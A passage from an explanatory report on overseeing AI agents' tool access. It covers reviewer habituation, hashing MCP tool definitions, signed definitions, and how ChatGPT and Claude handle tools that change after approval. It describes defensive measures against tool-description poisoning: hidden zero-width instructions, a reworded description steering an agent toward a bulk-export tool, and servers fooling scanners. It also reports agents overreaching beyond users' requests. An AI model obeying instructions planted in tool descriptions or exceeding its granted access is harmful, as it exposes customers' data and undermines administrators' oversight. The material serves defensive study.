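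To measure how many dangerous commands people miss, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Still, the drop within a session suggests that people weren't reading every prompt.

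Researchers saw similar effects with security warnings long before AI agents were in use. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of that research, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Such results may not apply to a quarterly review of one grant. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, a brain-imaging study, notes that its warnings were repeated within a short time, while people normally see them days or weeks apart. Reviewing 160 permissions in one sitting is much closer to the experimental conditions.

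There is some evidence that reviewers also approve more as months pass. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents. They approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the researchers did not measure its quality directly.

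Prompts can also be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of these 105, users had let actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the user's files. An access review line that reads only `tickets:write` has the same fault, since it doesn't mention that the agent could change a customer's e-mail address.

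The director could have left `update_ticket` in place and told the host to ask a person before each use, but an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests that this might not have helped much. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group, people had approved 133 when prompted. The group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than people who decided on each action individually.

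None of these studies examined how people review an agent's standing access. The employee studies cover access reviews, but only of employees' accounts. The prompt studies do involve agents, but the decisions in them are responses to prompts. Removing an agent's access may be easier in one way, because the agent won't take offence. But its owner might, and the owner is often a colleague with targets to meet.

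### Changes to the review that might help

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is a reason to give each reviewer a short list with the riskiest grants at the top. At the travel company, the customer database should come before the document search. This adds no work, although nobody has shown that it improves access reviews. In the student experiment, people who took longer were more frustrated but no more accurate overall, so extra time alone doesn't seem to help.

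Selecting "remove" in advance led each student to remove about ten more permissions than with no selection, but roughly half of those were needed. The groups differed significantly in the number of removals but not in accuracy. The result could be worse in a real organisation, where far less than half of the access is likely to be excessive. If 23 out of 100 grants are excessive and reviewers make errors at the same rates as the students, selecting "remove" in advance would lead them to remove about one more excessive grant and about five more needed ones.

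That may still be worthwhile for a sensitive grant that the company can restore within minutes. For most grants, a better form would leave the answer blank and ask for a reason to keep the access. Some reviewers will defeat this too. One of the experts whom Baumer and colleagues interviewed had required a note with each decision, and a user typed question marks into every field. (None of this affects the rule that access ends when nobody answers.)

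Having someone other than the requester decide removes an obvious conflict of interest. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals, but they didn't test either. A new reviewer may also know too little, like the system administrator who hadn't heard that two employees had left. The travel company deals with this by having the owner explain the access and the director decide.

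A company can also plant grants that a careful reviewer should remove. For example, the administrator might add a record for a survey tool whose trial ended in April, showing no calls since then and an owner in another department. The record should look ordinary but have no working credential behind it, so that keeping it does no harm. After the review, the administrator deletes the record and tells the reviewer it was planted. Planted grants test access reviews the way Anthropic's dangerous command tested prompts, because somebody knows the right answer in advance. Staff may resent being tested, so it's better to announce beforehand that some records are planted.

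### Letting software recommend the answer

Software can collect evidence faster than an administrator and can also suggest a decision. Microsoft tried this with its Access Review Agent, a preview feature of Entra. The agent recommended approving or denying each permission and explained why in a chat. The reviewer made the final decision. According to Microsoft, a fixed scoring method produced the recommendation, while a language model wrote the explanation and conducted the chat.

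The scoring was based on whether the person had signed in, had recently changed jobs or had left, whether similar colleagues had the same access, and what earlier reviewers had decided. These signals suit employees, but an AI agent has no leaving date, and none of the signals covered changed tool definitions or the other tools connected to the same agent. The feature handled at most 35 decisions per review and only one stage of approval. It couldn't handle reviews in which people assess their own access, or reviews of administrative roles in Entra and Azure, where a mistake could do serious harm.

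Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the preview on 27 March 2026 and never make the feature generally available. It cited customer feedback without saying what customers had disliked, and said it hoped to apply what it had learned to its ordinary access reviews.

A reviewer who gets a recommendation may stop looking for reasons against it. Baumer and colleagues regrouped their students' answers to see how much a wrong suggestion mattered. When the suggested answer was always right, students removed 64 of the 80 excessive permissions and 7 needed ones. When it was always wrong, they removed 59 excessive permissions and 13 needed ones. The students didn't follow the suggestions blindly, but the suggestions came without reasons, and a fluent explanation may be harder to resist. Using earlier decisions as a signal adds another risk, because a careless approval can then count in favor of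 later ones.

People aren't always better judges than software. In the test in which people refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89%. But recognising a destructive command is a different task from judging whether a support team still needs a tool. In separate tests on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, the check missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Software that reviews access grants could likewise treat an old justification as consent to continued access.

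The travel company could let software count the calls, match them to tickets and list the differences from the baseline. If the software also makes a recommendation, the director should write down a decision and a reason before reading the recommendation. The director can then look again at any points where the two disagree.

### Measuring whether reviews work

A review can count as complete even when the reviewer removes nothing. In the student experiment, one participant kept all 160 permissions and would still have counted towards the 100% completion rate that organisations like to report. A low completion rate is a useful warning, though, because it shows that people are ignoring review requests.

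The share of grants that reviewers narrow or remove is more informative, especially alongside usage logs. If the logs show dozens of unused tools and reviewers have changed nothing for a year, they probably aren't reading the evidence. The share shouldn't become a target, though, because removals can rise without decisions becoming more accurate, as happened in the experiment when "remove" was selected in advance. An organisation should also track how many removed grants it has to restore within a month or so.

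An unusually fast review may deserve a second look. Baumer and colleagues scored each student's final list by averaging the share of needed permissions it included and the share of unneeded ones it left out. The original list scored 87% and the average student reached 91%, but the six students who finished within six minutes averaged 77%, which is worse than if they had changed nothing. Six people is a small group, and one person who removes everything can lower its average a lot, so a fast review is only a reason to ask questions. The students also judged their own performance fairly well, so a form could ask reviewers how confident they are, though employees may be less candid if their manager reads the answer.

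The share of planted grants that reviewers catch is the closest measure of accuracy. It also estimates the chance that one review catches a problem, which determines how long a material change stays in place. The estimate will be rough. If an organisation with 40 grants plants four each quarter and reviewers catch 12 of the year's 16, the catch rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 50% to 90%.

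With four integrations, the travel company would have to wait years for a meaningful percentage. Instead, it could save the evidence from each review and, twice a year, give an old case to somebody who hasn't seen the decision. If that person would have removed a grant that the director kept, the two can go through the evidence together.

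## Detecting that a tool or server has changed

The travel company can find the vendor's export tool by the next morning if a program compares the server's current tool definitions each day with an exact copy of the ones the administrator approved on 2 March. The program can get the current definitions because the vendor's server sends them to any client with a valid token.

### Fingerprinting the definitions

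The program runs on the day of approval to create the baseline, and then every day or whenever the host connects:

1. It fetches the complete tool list with the agent's own token.
2. It puts each definition into a fixed format. MCP servers write definitions in JSON, a notation in which fields can come in a different order or with different spacing without any change in meaning. The program sorts the fields and removes the optional spacing.
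3. It computes a cryptographic hash of each definition, which serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a text of any length into 64 letters and digits. If one letter of the text changes, so does the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different text with the same hash.
4. It stores each hash with the full text and the date.
5. It compares the new hashes with the baseline and shows a reviewer the old and new text wherever they differ.

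In simplified form:

```
check(integration):
    tools = fetch_all_tools(integration, token = agent_token, use_cache = no)
    if the fetch failed: alert("could not check"); stop

    for each tool in tools:
        text = fixed_format(tool)
        current[tool.name] = { hash: sha256(text), text: text }
    save_to_history(integration, today, current)

    approved = load_baseline(integration)
    for each name in current or approved:
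        if name not in approved:      alert("new tool", current[name].text)
        else if name not in current:  alert("tool removed", name)
        else if the hashes differ:    alert("changed", approved[name].text,

current[name].text)
```

The program keeps every day's list, but as with the register, only an approval changes the baseline.

Small differences in formatting can cause false alarms. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, used hashes to track changes in the short server descriptions in the official MCP registry, a public catalogue, for 89 days. One check produced 34 false reports of outdated text out of 781 because it hashed the raw text, whereas the program that stored the original hashes had first removed surrounding spaces. The same code should therefore compute both the original hashes and those used in the daily check.

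The program shouldn't tidy up the text inside a definition, though. *MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) warns that descriptions can hide instructions in zero-width characters, which take up no space on a screen. If the program removed these characters before hashing, it would miss the change. It should show them to the reviewer as visible codes, because otherwise the old and new descriptions would look identical. Attackers can also put instructions in the description of a single input, such as the booking reference, so the hash has to cover the whole definition.

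The July 2026 version of MCP lets clients reuse a stored tool list for a time that the server suggests. The server may change its tools before that time is up, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026). A client that can't reach the server may also fall back on its stored list, so a check that relies on that list could report "no change" while the server is down. MCP's official Python toolkit has a `refresh` setting that skips the stored copy.

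A server may return different tools for different tokens, so if the program used the administrator's token, it might check a list that the agent never receives. A malicious server could also send the old list to anything that looks like a scanner. The host is therefore the best place for the comparison, because it can hash the exact list it is about to give the model.

### The comparison on day 47

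The vendor's update produces two alerts. The hashes below are invented and shortened:

| Tool | Approved on 2 March | Day 47 | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_customer` | `4be1…` | `9c07…` | Definition changed |
| `export_customers` | None | `d25a…` | New tool |

The hashes show the administrator where to look, and the stored text shows what happened:

```diff
  lookup_customer
-   "description": "Finds one customer by booking reference. Returns
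-                   contact details and current bookings."
+   "description": "Finds one customer by booking reference. Returns
+                   contact details and current bookings. To look up
+                   several customers, use export_customers."
```

+ export_customers
+   "description": "Exports contact details and bookings for all customers."
+   "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
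```

The extra sentence in the old tool's description directs the model to the new tool. The vendor may have added it to be helpful, but it makes the agent more likely to export every customer's details when somebody asks about two bookings. An administrator who saw only the new tool would miss the change to the old one.

A single hash for the whole server would also have changed on day 47, but the host could then only have kept or blocked the whole integration. With a hash for each tool, the host can block the export and leave the lookup available while somebody reads its new description. The difference is larger for a server like GitHub's, with more than 90 tools, where correcting a spelling mistake in one definition would change a single hash and put all the approvals in doubt.

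A matching hash doesn't prove that a tool is unaffected, because the model reads all the descriptions together. If the vendor had put the extra sentence in the export tool's description instead, the hash of `lookup_customer` would have stayed the same.

### How many alerts to expect

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, measured how many alerts such comparisons would produce. They installed 604 releases of 39 server packages and compared the tools in successive releases. They then counted how often different rules would ask somebody to approve an existing tool again:

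| Rule | When it asks | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Full match | The description or the inputs changed | 2,004 |
| Input match | The inputs changed | 1,197 |
| Widening | The inputs allow something they didn't allow before, or might | 645 |
| Compatibility | Some calls that used to work would now fail | 617 |

Each rule would also ask about 907 new tools.

Compatibility, which developers often use to judge whether an update is safe to install, is a poor guide to permissions. Of 580 changes that passed as compatible, 412 allowed the agent to send something new. In at least 76 of those, the new input could affect what the tool acted on, where data went or how a command ran. For example, Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands, added an input that lets the agent choose which program interprets the command. All the old calls still worked, but a company's existing rules about permitted commands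 might now mean something different.

The widening rule proposed by Ameur and colleagues raises about a third as many alerts as a full match and is designed to catch all 412. But it ignores descriptions, so on day 47 it would report the export tool as new and accept the extra sentence in `lookup_customer`. In Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, the whole attack was in a description. The rule can help the company rank the most worrying alerts first, but the company should still compare the descriptions. The rule's software can also be wrong. In a test with known answers, an earlier version missed 27 of 330 changes that widened a tool's inputs, and the researchers then corrected it.

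The 76 changes are about one in 26 of the 2,004, well below the one in ten used for material changes in the earlier model. However, some rewritten descriptions and new tools will have been material too. The workload varies greatly between servers. The official reference servers would have produced about one request for every three comparisons of successive releases, and popular third-party servers about eight per comparison. One server added two inputs to 37 tools, so the program should group identical differences and let the reviewer read them once.

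Bharti found that changes in the registry were similarly uneven. About three quarters of servers never changed their entry over the 89 days, while the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If the changes had fallen on servers at random, about 36% of entries would have changed within 30 days, but only 12% did.

A company can check every server every day, because computing a hash takes almost no computing power. When Bharti tested checking only the 5% of servers that had changed most often, this found only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. These figures are for registry entries, whose descriptions have at most 100 characters, and tool definitions may change at a different rate.

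### What MCP provides when a tool changes

The current version of MCP, released on 28 July 2026, replaced the one from November 2025. It leaves most of the work to the host:

| What a host might want | What MCP provides |
|---|---|
| Notice that the tool list has changed | Servers that support notices should send them to clients that have asked for them |
| Lists that are easy to compare | Servers should list unchanged tools in the same order |
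| Reliable hints about behaviour | Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server |
| A version number for each tool | Nothing |
| A signature or hash for each definition | Nothing |
| A duty to ask for approval again | Nothing |

A notice is a good reason to run the comparison immediately, but the company still needs the daily check. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that servers send the notice but does not require it, and a server's operator can hide a change by not sending one. The client has to open a separate connection to receive the notice, an arrangement that Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists as new in July. The notice contains no details, so the client has to fetch the list again to find out what changed. It refers to changes in "the list of available tools", so it is not entirely clear whether a reworded description counts.

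Annotations are worth including in the hash even though the vendor writes them. If a server withdraws its read-only hint, somebody should review the change. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) counted five proposals for new annotations by March. More annotations would let vendors describe their tools in more detail, but a dishonest vendor could fill them in falsely.

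MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) describes a proposal to require servers to publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool. The proposal was still open on 1 May, and the July list of changes doesn't include it. A draft on the website of the IETF, which develops internet standards, covers signed tool definitions, but anyone can submit a draft. Published hashes would save each customer some work, but an intruder who controlled a server could publish a new hash along with the new definition, so customers would still need their own copy of the old definition.

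A company that kept no copy of a server's tool definitions can't get one from the official registry either. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined 72,606 version records there and found no tool definitions. The records do show when a server's remote address changes. Of 8,900 servers with more than one version, 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different host while keeping the same name. Most had probably just switched providers, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Kraishan recommends that clients store the host name and alert the user if it changes. The travel company's register already contains the address, so the daily program can compare that too.

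### ETDI: signed and versioned definitions

A hash shows that a definition has changed but not who changed it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to MCP, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, that would add this information. For the customer database, it would work like this:

1. The vendor gives each definition a version number and lists the permissions that the tool needs, such as `customers:read`. The vendor then signs the definition with a private key.
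2. The host checks the signature with the vendor's public key. If somebody without the private key has altered the definition, the check fails.
3. The administrator approves the tool, and the host stores the version, the permissions and a hash of the definition.
4. When the host receives the definition again, it compares it with the stored approval. It asks the administrator about a higher version number. If the number is the same but the text is different, it records possible tampering and asks again. The host's own policy determines what happens with an older version.

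In a variant that uses OAuth, a trusted login service issues a token tied to one version of the tool and its scopes. To add write access, the vendor would need a new version and a new approval.

On day 47, the vendor would have had to sign the new description and the export tool, and both would have triggered a prompt from the host. An intruder who controlled the server but didn't have the signing key couldn't have produced valid signatures. The travel company's own hashes would reveal the same two changes, but couldn't show whether the vendor or an intruder had made them.

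ETDI assumes that the user and the host are trustworthy, that the host has the right public key, and that the vendor keeps the private key safe. It also depends on the vendor to declare changes honestly. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a wallpaper tool whose vendor changes its code to upload financial documents but still calls it version 1.0. If the tool's definition stays the same, its signature remains valid. They suggest adding a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests that the service accepts. This would reveal a new kind of request, but the vendor could still change the code without changing the contract. The paper's conclusion that ETDI "effectively mitigates" such attacks is therefore too strong for changes that affect only the code.

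Bhatt and colleagues published prototype code but no measurements of detection, false alarms or delay. They acknowledge that ETDI would need broad adoption by both tool providers and hosts. The July version of MCP doesn't include ETDI, and no major host seems to have adopted it.

### Locked versions for local servers

A company can decide when a server's code changes if the server runs on the company's own machines. A host's settings often contain a command that downloads a package and starts it. This command may fetch the newest release unless it specifies a version, such as `example-server@1.4.2`. A company that had locked `postmark-mcp` at version 1.0.15 this way would not have received the release that copied its e-mails.

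A server's version number doesn't cover the packages the server uses. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept 16 published servers at fixed versions and repeated the same calls for eleven weeks. Three tools began to return different error messages after a reinstall, although their version numbers had not changed. The toolkit they shared accepted a range of versions of another library, and the reinstall had picked a newer one. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version and hash of every package, so the installer rejects anything else.

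Locking a version also keeps out security fixes, so somebody has to watch for updates and read what changed before moving to a new version. Automated scanners can help, but their accuracy varies. Kraishan checked by hand 42 warnings about servers passing on a caller's credentials and 42 about command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands. Of the credential warnings, 33 were correct, compared with only 7 of the command-injection warnings.

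A locked package may also do little more than forward requests to a service elsewhere. In that case, the lock keeps the forwarding code from changing, but the service can still change.

### Code that changes behind the same definition

If the vendor had left its definitions unchanged on day 47 but changed the code of `lookup_customer` to also send each record to an advertising company, every hash would still have matched. Ameur and colleagues staged a change of this kind, and none of the rules they tested stopped it, including one that required an exact match.

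Ordinary updates can have the same effect. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares releases of widely used servers in which the same call has different security effects. If an agent asks GitHub's server to create a repository without specifying whether it should be private, version 1.3 creates a public one and version 1.4 creates a private one. The tool's definition also changed between those versions, so a hash of it would reveal the update. But two releases of the reference server for Git, a system for tracking changes to code, behaved differently even though the relevant definition was the same.

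No single method closes this gap, and all of them cost something:

| Method | What it can prevent or reveal | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the server in-house | Outsiders replacing the server's code | Changes in services that the server calls | The company has to host and update it |
| Repeated test calls | Different answers to the same request | Side effects that don't alter the answer | Extra calls and safe test data |
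| Monitoring answers and destinations | Extra records, new fields, unfamiliar recipients | What a remote vendor does with the data | Somebody has to define what is normal and handle alerts |
| Attested builds | Code that doesn't match its published source | Harmful code in the published source | The vendor has to support them |
| Notice by contract | Changes that the vendor plans and declares | Intruders and dishonest vendors | Negotiation, which small customers may lose |

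The travel company can't run the vendor's database, but it could write a small MCP server that calls the vendor's ordinary API. This server would offer only `lookup_customer`, with a description that the company controls. If the vendor then added an export, the agent wouldn't see it. The company would have to maintain the server, and the vendor could still change what happens behind the API.

#### Test calls

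When someone approves a tool, Chen and colleagues' system sends it up to 512 test calls and stores the answers. Later it repeats a random selection of those calls and compares the new answers with the stored ones. The selection has to be secret, because a server that could recognize the repeated calls could answer them correctly and misbehave on all the others.

In one experiment, the researchers altered tools so that ten gave wrong answers to some requests. At least one stored call could reveal the change in eight of the ten. An exact comparison missed 15% of these changes on average with 8 calls, 0.6% with 32 and none with 64. The other two tools passed every time because no stored call triggered the altered behaviour. The comparison raised no false alarms on the original tools, or on another 67 whose behaviour had stayed the same.

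If a changed tool gives different answers to a share p of all possible requests, the chance that at least one of m random test calls reveals it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

Calling a tool 64 times has a 96% chance of revealing misbehavior that occurs on one request in 20, but only a 6% chance if it occurs on one request in 1,000. Code that treated only one airline's customers differently could easily go unnoticed.

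Answers also change for innocent reasons. In the eleven-week study, 7 of 59 tools gave different answers even though their versions were fixed. These were the three with new error messages, three that reported the weather, and one that recommended documentation. None of the changes was evidence of malice. Sixteen of the 59 tools gave somewhat variable answers even without any updates, so comparing their answers exactly would produce false alarms.

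Chen and colleagues also tried the checks on an agent doing 16 tasks with altered tools. At least one wrong value reached 15 tasks without the checks and 9 with them. The benchmark counted every task as successful in both cases, so success on a task is a poor sign that an agent's tools are working correctly.

The travel company could invent 50 customers whose bookings never change, and look them all up every day. It would have to mark these lookups in the log, because they don't belong to any ticket and would otherwise look like misuse. Testing the e-mail sender is harder, because each test sends a real message and the tool's response may not reveal a change, as with `postmark-mcp`.

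#### Answers and destinations

The host can also monitor what tools return when customers ask real questions. `lookup_customer` should return one customer at a time, with contact details and current bookings. The host could send an alert if an answer contains two customers or a field that isn't in the register. Searching answers for text that looks like a passport number would reveal that staff had started typing passport numbers into notes, which comparing definitions could not show.

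The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server publish the format of its answers and recommends that clients check the answers against it. The database vendor hasn't published a format, so the company would have to write one itself.

For a local server, the company can list the network addresses that the server needs and block the rest. This wouldn't necessarily have stopped `postmark-mcp`, since a hidden copy of an e-mail can go through the same service as the original. The company would be more likely to find the copy in the service's own log of recipients. For a remote server, the company can't see where the vendor sends data, but it could give an invented customer an e-mail address that it uses nowhere else. A message to that address would show that somebody had passed on the data, though not who, and the lack of a message wouldn't show that the data had stayed private.

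#### Attested builds and contracts

An attested build comes with a signed record of the source code that produced it. Before installing a package, a company can check that the record matches the code somebody reviewed. With a remote server, the customer also has to know which program is running. Special hardware can sign a statement identifying that program, but the vendor has to use such hardware and publish something to compare the statement with. Kraishan notes that signing and build records are still largely absent from the MCP ecosystem, so few customers can rely on them yet.

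A contract can require notice of changes that no program can detect from outside. The travel company could ask for 30 days' notice of any new tool, input, scope or recipient of its data, and of any sale of the vendor's business. The contract should name these events, because a vendor who promises notice of "significant changes" may not consider a new export tool significant.

The notices also make the daily alerts easier to interpret. If the vendor announced an export tool in March and the comparison finds it in April, the administrator knows where it came from and only has to decide whether the agent should have it. If the tool appears without notice, either the vendor broke the contract or someone else made the change, and the administrator should phone the vendor to find out which.

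## How AI platforms handle tools that change after approval

If the travel company's support agent ran in ChatGPT or Claude, the platform's rules would determine whether, on day 47, the model kept receiving the tool definitions that the administrator approved or received the vendor's new ones as soon as they appeared. OpenAI and Anthropic have quite different rules, and both changed their documentation during 2026, so any account of the rules needs a date.

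An administrator needs to know whether a platform freezes a tool's definition once it is approved, whom it notifies when a tool changes, whether new tools are on or off by default, and whether the administrator can require a changed tool to be approved again.

### OpenAI's earlier rule

OpenAI runs a directory of integrations by outside developers, which it used to call apps and now distributes as plugins. People at OpenAI test each one before listing it. Under the earlier rule, once an app was published, OpenAI locked the text that the model would read about its tools: their names, descriptions and signatures (the inputs each tool accepts). Developers had to resubmit the app to change any of these or add a tool. A developer quotes this rule in *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum.

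According to another forum thread, *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, OpenAI stored the server's tool list when the developer submitted a new version, but ChatGPT kept using the old list until OpenAI approved the new version and the developer published it. ChatGPT sent tool calls to the developer's live server the whole time.

If developers updated the server before the review, the new code ran for users whose ChatGPT still had the old definitions. If they waited, the reviewers would test a server that didn't match the submission. One answer in the thread, apparently from OpenAI staff, suggested keeping old tools working for two or three versions. A developer in the thread waited about two weeks for approval, which the same respondent blamed on a surge in submissions.

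The lock also failed at least once, when ChatGPT started loading new versions of some apps' interface files before anyone had approved them. The respondent called this a bug.

### Daily scans instead of a lock

By 5 November 2026 OpenAI had a different rule, which OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* sets out. The first review still involves people. The developer supplies a test account, a video, five requests that the plugin should handle and three that it should refuse. After publication, OpenAI scans the developer's server every day:

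| Change | What happens in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| A tool's definition changes and passes the automated checks | The new definition goes live |
| A tool's definition changes and the checks flag it | OpenAI holds the update, and the approved definition stays in use |
| The server offers a new tool | The tool stays unavailable until approved |
| The server drops a tool | The tool disappears after a scan |
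| The developer changes the plugin's listing or its written instructions | The developer has to upload a new package, which gets its own checks and review |
| The server moves to a new address | The developer has to contact OpenAI's support |

OpenAI judges each tool separately, so one flagged description doesn't delay the others. The developer can fix the problem and ask for another scan, or appeal to the review team. Automatic updates stop during an appeal.

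OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the date of the switch. Its *Plugin UI changelog* had no entry for it on 27 October, though the log mostly covers how plugins look and behave on screen.

If changes are equally likely at any hour, developers now wait half a day on average for a change to be scanned, compared with the two weeks in the forum thread. The shorter wait also helps users when the change corrects a misleading description. Checks are also more regular, because OpenAI scans every published server daily and no longer waits for a developer to submit something.

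OpenAI says that under the new rule, ChatGPT uses a new definition only after it has passed the checks. As with the lock, this prevents a server from showing the scanner one description and the model another.

OpenAI gave up a person's judgement on each change. It is hard to say how much protection was lost, because OpenAI has published no figures on how many harmful changes either method caught. Reviewers with a two-week backlog may not have read every description closely. But software that looks for rule violations could easily accept the sentence that the database vendor added on day 47, which only recommends the export tool to anyone with several customers to look up.

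Under the lock, the tool definition that a customer's administrator had read stayed in use until OpenAI approved another version, but now the definition can change from one day to the next.

The documentation doesn't define which updates are "eligible" to go live automatically, or specify whether a person or a program approves a new tool. It also doesn't make clear whether the scan covers a server's general instructions. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has read these instructions along with the tool definitions, for information on how the server's tools fit together. Appeals don't cover these instructions. A company that compares definitions itself should add them to its baseline, because they can influence the model as much as a tool's description can.

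Neither rule stops developers from changing a tool's code, and new code behind an unchanged definition runs immediately. OpenAI asks developers to keep their servers compatible with the approved definitions until an update goes live, which implies that calls still reach the live server. Holding an update can even widen the gap between a tool's description and its code, since the model may read last month's description while the server runs this week's code.

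### New actions in a ChatGPT workspace

OpenAI's decision about a tool applies to every customer. A company can then restrict its own workspace, which is its shared ChatGPT account. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, as of 2 December 2026, gives administrators three settings for new actions, which is OpenAI's word for an app's new tools. If the travel company used the database through a published plugin, the settings would treat two possible additions like this, once OpenAI had approved them:

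| Setting | `export_customers`, which only reads | `update_customer`, which writes |
|---|---|---|
| Enable all new actions | On | On |
| Only enable new read actions | On | Off |
| Disable new actions | Off | Off |

The middle setting would let the export through, assuming ChatGPT classes it as a read action. With a database full of personal data, most of the danger comes from reading the data, so the travel company should choose "Disable new actions".

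An administrator can also choose a permissive setting without realizing it. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (June 2026) explains that choosing "Read actions" for an app also sets future read actions to be enabled automatically. Choosing both read and write actions does the same for everything the app adds later. To prevent this, the administrator has to notice the second setting and change it.

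The "Disable new actions" setting affects only actions added after it is selected. If the administrator selects it on day 48, an export action that ChatGPT enabled the day before stays on until somebody switches it off. Some apps don't offer the setting, so the company can only allow or disable the whole app. OpenAI's guidance for administrators also doesn't describe a way to hold back a changed definition of an existing action.

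OpenAI generally turns new plugins and apps off by default in Enterprise and Edu workspaces, but Business workspaces start with apps enabled. When it moved its actions for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides into the Google Drive app, those actions were off by default for Enterprise and Edu customers and on for Business customers. A company on the Business plan that had approved Drive for finding files may therefore also have received actions for documents and spreadsheets.

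ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which companies build for their own tasks, have separate controls. The person who builds the agent chooses which actions it may use and when it asks for approval. If the support agent were one of these, the administrator would have to check the agent's settings as well as the app's.

### Custom servers in ChatGPT

A company can also connect ChatGPT to an MCP server that isn't in the directory. OpenAI doesn't verify these custom apps and advises customers to add only those they know and trust. Yet it restricts changes to them more tightly than changes to the plugins it has reviewed. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, as of 22 November 2026, ChatGPT stores a snapshot of the server's tools and their inputs when an administrator first approves the connection. Later changes don't apply until an administrator reviews and publishes them.

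For the travel company, the process on an Enterprise plan would go like this:

1. On day 47 the vendor adds the export and rewords the lookup. ChatGPT keeps using the snapshot, and the agent can't call the export.
2. The administrator opens the app's action controls and presses "Refresh".
3. ChatGPT shows the reworded description next to the old one and lists the export as a new action, switched off.
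4. The administrator decides about each change and publishes the result.

This is close to what a careful company would build for itself. Its weakness is the second step, which relies on administrators to notice that an app needs review. OpenAI states that it doesn't proactively notify them. If the vendor's change is incompatible with the snapshot, the agent's calls may start to fail, but the error message doesn't mention a refresh. In the thread *MCP App updates / notification*, a developer asked for prompts telling users to reconnect, and a reply called the missing notices a known limitation.

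A compatible change may cause no error. The company could run for a year on the original snapshot, which would keep the export out but leave the administrator unaware that the vendor had added it. The company's own daily comparison detects the change and alerts the administrator, who then presses "Refresh" and reads the differences.

According to the June whitepaper, ChatGPT's controls on custom servers don't directly govern Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, when people use it from a command line or a code editor. For Codex, administrators can distribute a separate requirements file that limits which MCP servers users may enable. An approval record that says "frozen in ChatGPT" therefore wouldn't cover a developer who uses the same server in Codex.

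### Anthropic's directory

Anthropic calls its integrations connectors, and it leaves changes to a listed connector's server to the developer. In July 2026, Anthropic told developers in *Manage your listing after publishing* that they could add, change or remove tools without resubmitting, and that there was "no scheduled re-review". Claude would pick up the new tools the next time it connected. By 1 December, Anthropic had removed the statement about re-review, but developers still only had to deploy the change to their server.

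As a result, a connector's directory page can fall behind the server. The tool names on the page are part of the listing, and a reviewer has to approve changes to them. An administrator who reads the listing may see one tool while the server offers two.

In its directory policy of 15 April, Anthropic (2026) says that it conducts "both initial and ongoing reviews" and that software must keep meeting the requirements to stay listed. The policy doesn't specify how often these reviews happen or what triggers them.

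The first review also varies in depth. Anthropic scans each submitted server automatically and by default lists it as a Community connector. It may then give especially useful connectors a Verified review, in which people test every tool. Both kinds run the same way, so an administrator can learn from the label how thoroughly Anthropic checked the connector at one time, but the label doesn't limit later changes.

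Anthropic relies on developers' own labels for part of its protection. Every tool in the directory must carry a hint about whether it only reads data or can modify or delete it. Claude can run read-only tools without asking the user each time, but it always asks before running destructive ones. However, a developer can add a tool and its hint after the review that presumably led Anthropic to trust the server's hints. The vendor's export tool is labeled read-only, so on day 47 Claude might offer it to the model and let it run without a prompt.

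Anthropic checks plugins, which package instructions, settings and other files for Claude, more closely. When a developer changes the files, the directory runs the same validation and security scan as for the first submission. If the new version fails or needs a reviewer, the directory keeps serving the last published one. Anthropic can run these checks because it can inspect the files. If a plugin connects to a remote server, the developer can still change that server's code without updating the plugin.

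### What an organisation can restrict in Claude

As of 2 December 2026, Anthropic lets the administrators of Claude Team and Enterprise plans, whom it calls Owners, set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". They can also choose one setting for a whole category, such as all read-only tools. Anthropic doesn't say in its instructions which setting applies to a tool that the vendor adds later. The new tool might take the setting of its category, but an administrator would have to test this.

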